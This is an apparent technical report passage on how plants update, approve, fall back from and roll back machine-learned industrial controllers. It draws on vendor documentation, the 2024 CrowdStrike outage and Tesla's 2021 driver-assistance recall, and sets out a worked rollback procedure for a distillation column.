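*Updating the AI model*, published by the German industrial controller maker Beckhoff, explains how to replace a trained model in the company's TwinCAT software. The model is in one file and a description of its inputs and outputs is in another. If the inputs and outputs stay the same, an engineer can copy over the new files, close the current session with one command and load the new model with a second. The control program keeps running and nobody has to recompile it. The model can't compute anything between the two commands, so the plant needs something else to hold the valves in the meantime. A change to the inputs or outputs requires a different procedure.

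Beckhoff's *Make model description files available on the Server Device* explains that a hash, a short fingerprint computed from data, confirms that the two files belong together. This protects against mixing up files, but it would not catch the scaling error above if the scaling happens elsewhere in the control program, because both model files would be the right ones. According to Beckhoff's workflow page, users can also add metadata to the description file, and that would be a good place for the scaling version and the approval number.

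Beckhoff's *Conversion from ONNX to XML and BML* describes another function that would suit rollback, which lets an engineer load several models of identical structure together and switch between them without delay. Beckhoff suggests it for machines with different working ranges, but a plant could also use it to load the old and updated versions of a model. This would not work if the update changed the model's architecture.

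According to Beckhoff's *File management of the ML description files*, an update through the engineering project requires a restart, but the control program's own interface can load a new file without one. Loading without a restart is convenient but creates a security risk, because someone with access to the file and a few variables could replace a controller without any visible interruption. The plant should therefore log every load.

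Siemens packages a trained model with definitions of its data interfaces. According to Siemens, its AI Asset Manager can then deploy the model to many shop-floor devices, monitor it with user-defined measures, and start or stop it. An AWS blog describes how a model moves from a registry in the cloud to a manager in the factory and then to the device that runs it. A stop command takes a bad model out of service, but the plant can restore the old one only if someone has kept its complete package.

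Yokogawa's published workflow is less detailed and does not cover how the plant approves or removes a later model. Donepudi and colleagues describe software that uses two years of process history to build a simulator and train a controller in it. The finished model and a report then go to a plant station that exchanges data with the control system.

The other vendor material is mostly advertising. AspenTech, which sells predictive controllers, says in *Aspen DMC3 Builder* that the software manages a controller's entire life cycle, from data collection to maintenance. In *Aspen DMC3 Adaptive Process Control*, it adds that the controller "automatically adapts" to changing conditions. A buyer can't tell from either description whether the software keeps old models or who approves an adaptation. In *Myth Busters*, Buenemann (2024), an Imubit product manager, writes that retraining for very different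 operations takes "a few quick hours overnight", but does not say what checks the new model must pass before it takes over or how to return to the old one.

Plants have had version control for conventional programs for years. AUVESY-MDT's *Restoring a previous version of a program* shows how to check whether the program running on a Rockwell controller matches the archived one, and how to retrieve an earlier version. VTScada, a supervisory control system, keeps a change history, can reverse a change, and logs which version each computer is running. A plant can store a learned controller's files in such a system. But an engineer can read what changed between two versions of a conventional program, whereas comparing two versions of a learned controller would show thousands of different numbers.

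Some equipment keeps only one backup program. The industrial controller described in Atlas Copco's *Introduction to Controller Software and Data Management* has one active and one stored program, and an operator can swap them. A new program always goes into the stored slot, so if version B has replaced version A, loading version C overwrites version A. The device can then return only to version B, so the plant needs to archive older versions elsewhere.

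### Retraining every day, or seven times a day

Luo and colleagues retrained their cooling controller daily on all data collected so far. Early models had low prediction error, but their predictions did not depend on the actions at all, because the old rule-based controller had rarely varied them. The team therefore wrote tests based on a few dozen known relationships, such as how much predicted energy use changes when a chiller's temperature setpoint moves by 0.5 °F. The average error across these relationships became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

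This is a sensible test for a controller that has no simulator, though a model could pass on the average with one relationship badly wrong. It is unclear whether the test applied to every daily retraining or only to changes in the network's design. The safety appendix explains how to switch the learned controller off, but gives no procedure for restoring the previous day's model. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), an earlier account of Google's data-centre cooling, likewise describes a smooth transfer to ordinary rules and doesn't mention earlier models.

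Retraining is more automated at Liveline Technologies, which supplies controllers to car-parts factories that process polymers. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (Gu, Cook and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by people at the company, describes a system in production since 2023. Each product has a model of the process and a policy trained against that model. The software checks every week whether either needs retraining. If so, it trains several variants with different network types or learning algorithms and tests them on production runs that it kept out of training. The best variant goes live without needing anyone's approval if it beats the current one overall and meets fixed thresholds.

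The system manages over 200 pairs of models on ten production lines, and each product averages 3.2 retraining cycles a quarter. If that average applies to every pair, the system runs about seven cycles a day, far too many to roll out each one in stages. About two thirds of the cycles follow a change in equipment or process, and the rest follow a loss of performance. The pass rate for retrained models is 78%.

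When a new policy fails its test, the system falls back to PID control, which always runs in parallel. Gu and colleagues do not explain why the previous policy could not stay in use instead. Keeping it would often be better, since the learned controllers scored 3.37 to 3.81 on the company's measure of process stability and PID control scored 3.05. PID control has also taken over during a change of models, and once in an early deployment when the learned controller's setpoints went beyond what operators were comfortable with, and production continued each time.

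In that early deployment, people rejected a learned controller, but the plant replaced it with PID control, and the paper does not report a return to an earlier version. Gu and colleagues later gave half the weight in the policy's score to staying close to the operators' usual settings. With that term switched off in a six-month trial, operators overrode 23% of the policies that had passed the other checks. This figure is rough, because the trial covered only 15 policies and 23% of 15 is not a whole number. It still suggests that a plant with an automatic gate needs operators who can overrule it.

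### Who may install an update?

Some vendors let customers train their own controllers. Buenemann reports that several of the largest energy companies do so with Imubit's software. Yokogawa's *AI Control Learning Service* also lets customers work independently. They need access to the service, an edge controller (a small industrial computer near the equipment), a software package and a licence (Yokogawa, 2023). A plant that trains its own controller can decide when a new version goes live, but it also has to do the testing.

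In the cooling trials, the building's operator had to flip a switch before the facility accepted the learned controller's setpoints. Either the operator or Trane could turn learned control off, but only Trane could turn it back on after a manual stop. The switch allowed learned control in general rather than a specific model version, so with daily retraining, permission given on Monday also covered the model produced on Thursday.

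A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 showed the risk of leaving installation to the vendor. CrowdStrike's software watches computers for signs of an attack, using small data files that describe suspicious behaviour. According to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of the software went first to CrowdStrike's own machines and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The data files skipped those stages. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released a data file that crashed Windows computers, and withdrew it 78 minutes later.

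CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch much like the scaling error on the column. The file's definition had 21 input fields, but the software supplied only 20 values. Earlier files, and all 12 automated test cases, allowed any value in the last field, so the software never tried to read the missing value. The July file required a specific value there, so the software tried to read it and crashed. The program that checked new files was also written to expect 21 inputs, so it passed the file. CrowdStrike had relied on that check, a stress test in March and four earlier files that had worked.

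The faulty file was not a learned model, so the incident is not evidence about retraining. The company's AI models came with the software releases and so went through the stages. It does show that the label on an update can determine how much testing the update gets. A plant that stages new code but treats a file of weights as data could repeat the mistake. The test must also run the candidate on the same software as the plant, because a checker built to expect different inputs can approve a file that the real system can't handle.

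Withdrawing the file also took much less time than recovering the affected computers. The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the file, but CrowdStrike could not report about 99% of its Windows sensors back online until 29 July. The company has since added staged releases for these files and let customers control when they arrive. A plant can ask its vendor for the same control. For example, the vendor could deliver version B to an archive that the controller cannot read, and only the plant's engineers could copy it from there.

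### Fallback, then rollback

Fallback replaces the learned controller with something else, such as an operator or fixed setpoints held by base-layer control, while rollback restores an earlier version of the learned controller. Staff at the butadiene plant in Yokkaichi mention both in their interview with Yokogawa. They say they can stop the AI and return to normal operation of the control system if things go wrong. If a new model they are building doesn't work, "we can go right back to our current model". They do not report having had to do so.

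Fallback comes first because it is quick and does not depend on any learned model. At Yokkaichi, though, it would mean moving two valves by hand again, which is a good reason to follow it with a rollback. On the column, the whole sequence could look like this:

1. An alarm or an operator detects the fault and takes closed-loop authority away from version B.
2. Base-layer control moves steam and reflux gradually to fixed values.
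3. Engineers save version B's files and recent logs, restore version A with its scaling, tags and limits, and rerun the stored readings.
4. They initialise version A's internal state from recent measurements.
5. Version A runs in shadow mode until its moves look reasonable, then takes over within narrow limits, and later with its normal authority.

A plant can't rely on an alarm alone to catch a bad update. Qin and colleagues deliberately damaged twelve robot skills. Their promotion gate rejected all twelve, but also 22.5% of undamaged candidates. When they deployed the damaged skills anyway, a detector that watched for drops in performance caught nine. The three it missed all came from one training seed. Twelve cases are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but the misses are a reason to keep the live trial's stop rules in force and let operators start a rollback themselves.

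The second step moves the valves gradually to safe fixed values, because freezing them where version B left them would keep its last error in place. If the steam valve is at 62% and its safe value is 50%, a ramp of 2 percentage points a minute takes six minutes and avoids a sudden drop in vapour flow. In an emergency, the interlock still cuts the steam at once.

The fourth step matters if the controller remembers anything. Suppose version A uses a smoothed temperature deviation $h$, which it updates each minute from the latest deviation $y$:

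$$h_t=0.9\,h_{t-1}+0.1\,y_t$$

If the column has been 2 °C too warm for an hour but version A restarts with $h=0$, version A at first behaves as if the temperature were on target. The error in $h$ shrinks by a tenth each minute and takes 22 minutes to fall below 0.2 °C. Restoring the value stored when version A last ran would be no better, because that value is weeks old. Engineers can avoid the problem by feeding version A the last few hours of readings before it takes over. A network with memory has many such values, and the same method sets them all.

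Timers are part of the internal state too. On the Darmstadt heating network, a heat and power unit must run for at least three hours once it starts. If a rollback reset the timer for that minimum, the unit would stay on for another three hours, even if it had already been running all day.

The last step, returning control to the learned controller, should require a person. Lademann and colleagues let their controller resume automatically once the buffer tank's temperature is back in range, which makes sense after a brief disturbance. After a bad update, automatic resumption would return control to the faulty version each time the fixed rules brought the temperature back in range.

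### Tesla's weekend withdrawal in October 2021

Tesla used both fallback and rollback when it withdrew a driver-assistance release, which Gizmodo identifies as version 10.3 of the "Full Self-Driving" software. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), which Tesla submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the company sent the update to cars in a limited early-access programme late on Saturday 23 October. The next morning, drivers began to report false collision warnings and unexpected automatic braking.

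Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. It disabled the warnings and automatic braking on the other cars, returned those cars to "the nearest available version", or did both. Its engineers reproduced the fault and wrote a correction by that evening, tested it overnight, and began sending it out on Monday morning. The recall covered 11,728 cars. Tesla had received 39 reports that were or might be related to the fault, and knew of no crashes or injuries.

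The cause was a lost connection between two chips when a car came out of standby. The neural networks that interpret the camera images then ran less consistently, and the system misjudged the speed of other vehicles. The report does not attribute the fault to retraining. A plant could have a similar problem with version B if the program that delivers its readings does not restart properly, and tests of the network alone would not find it.

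Tesla could act quickly because it could change the software in thousands of cars remotely and return many of them to an earlier version. Having so many cars also made the fault easier to notice. The 39 reports were about one for every 300 cars, although some drivers may not have reported a problem. A plant with a single column might run for months before a fault that rare appeared. Cars with the function disabled had no automatic emergency braking until they received the correction or Tesla re-enabled it. The column's fallback also has drawbacks, mainly wasted steam and product.

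### When the old version is no longer safe to restore

Both companies could withdraw their updates within hours or a day, while almost everything around the software was still the same. A plant may discover a fault in version B only after months, when version A may no longer fit the plant. Qin and colleagues point out that, unlike with ordinary software, restoring a skill's old parameters may not restore its performance, which depends on surroundings that may have changed since training.

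The cooling controller, for example, had to keep the chilled water at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C), measured by a sensor in the common supply pipe. At times, a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the one in the pipe, so the controller learned to set that chiller to 47 °F to get 45 °F water in the pipe. If technicians correct the chiller's sensor and engineers retrain the model but later restore the old one, it may again set the chiller to 47 °F, and the water in the pipe will then be at 47 °F, above the limit. Luo and colleagues do not report such a case, but their data show a sudden jump after a sensor calibration.

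A change of units can cause a similar problem on the column. Suppose it separates acetone from toluene, and the plant replaces an analyser that reported mole percent with one that reports percent by mass. Acetone molecules are lighter than toluene molecules, so a product with 99.0 mole percent acetone now reads as 98.4. Version A would respond as if purity had fallen and use more steam. The engineers could convert the reading back before it reaches version A, but they would have to test the conversion first.

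Limits also go out of date. If the plant has lowered the column's pressure ceiling since it approved version A, the old configuration still contains the higher one. Restoring that configuration in full would bring back the higher limit, while running the old weights with the new limit would create a combination that nobody has tested. Either way, version A is now a candidate and needs revalidation.

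Version A is a reasonable rollback choice in the first weeks after version B goes live, because it ran the column for eight weeks with the new reboiler. To keep it available for longer, the plant can list the equipment, sensors and limits each version is approved for. For any later plant change, staff can then state on the change form whether it affects an item on version A's list. If it does, the plant should mark version A as unavailable until it passes the regression suite again.

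Engineers can also leave version A running in shadow mode after the switch. This keeps its internal state current and lets them spot a missing tag or an implausible request before they need to switch back. They would still have to rerun the suite after a change to the plant.

If no earlier version qualifies, the plant has only its fallback until the engineers correct version B or validate another candidate. The fallback can also go out of date. A fixed steam flow that suited the fouled reboiler delivers 30% more heat with the clean one, so the engineers should recalculate it before giving version B control.
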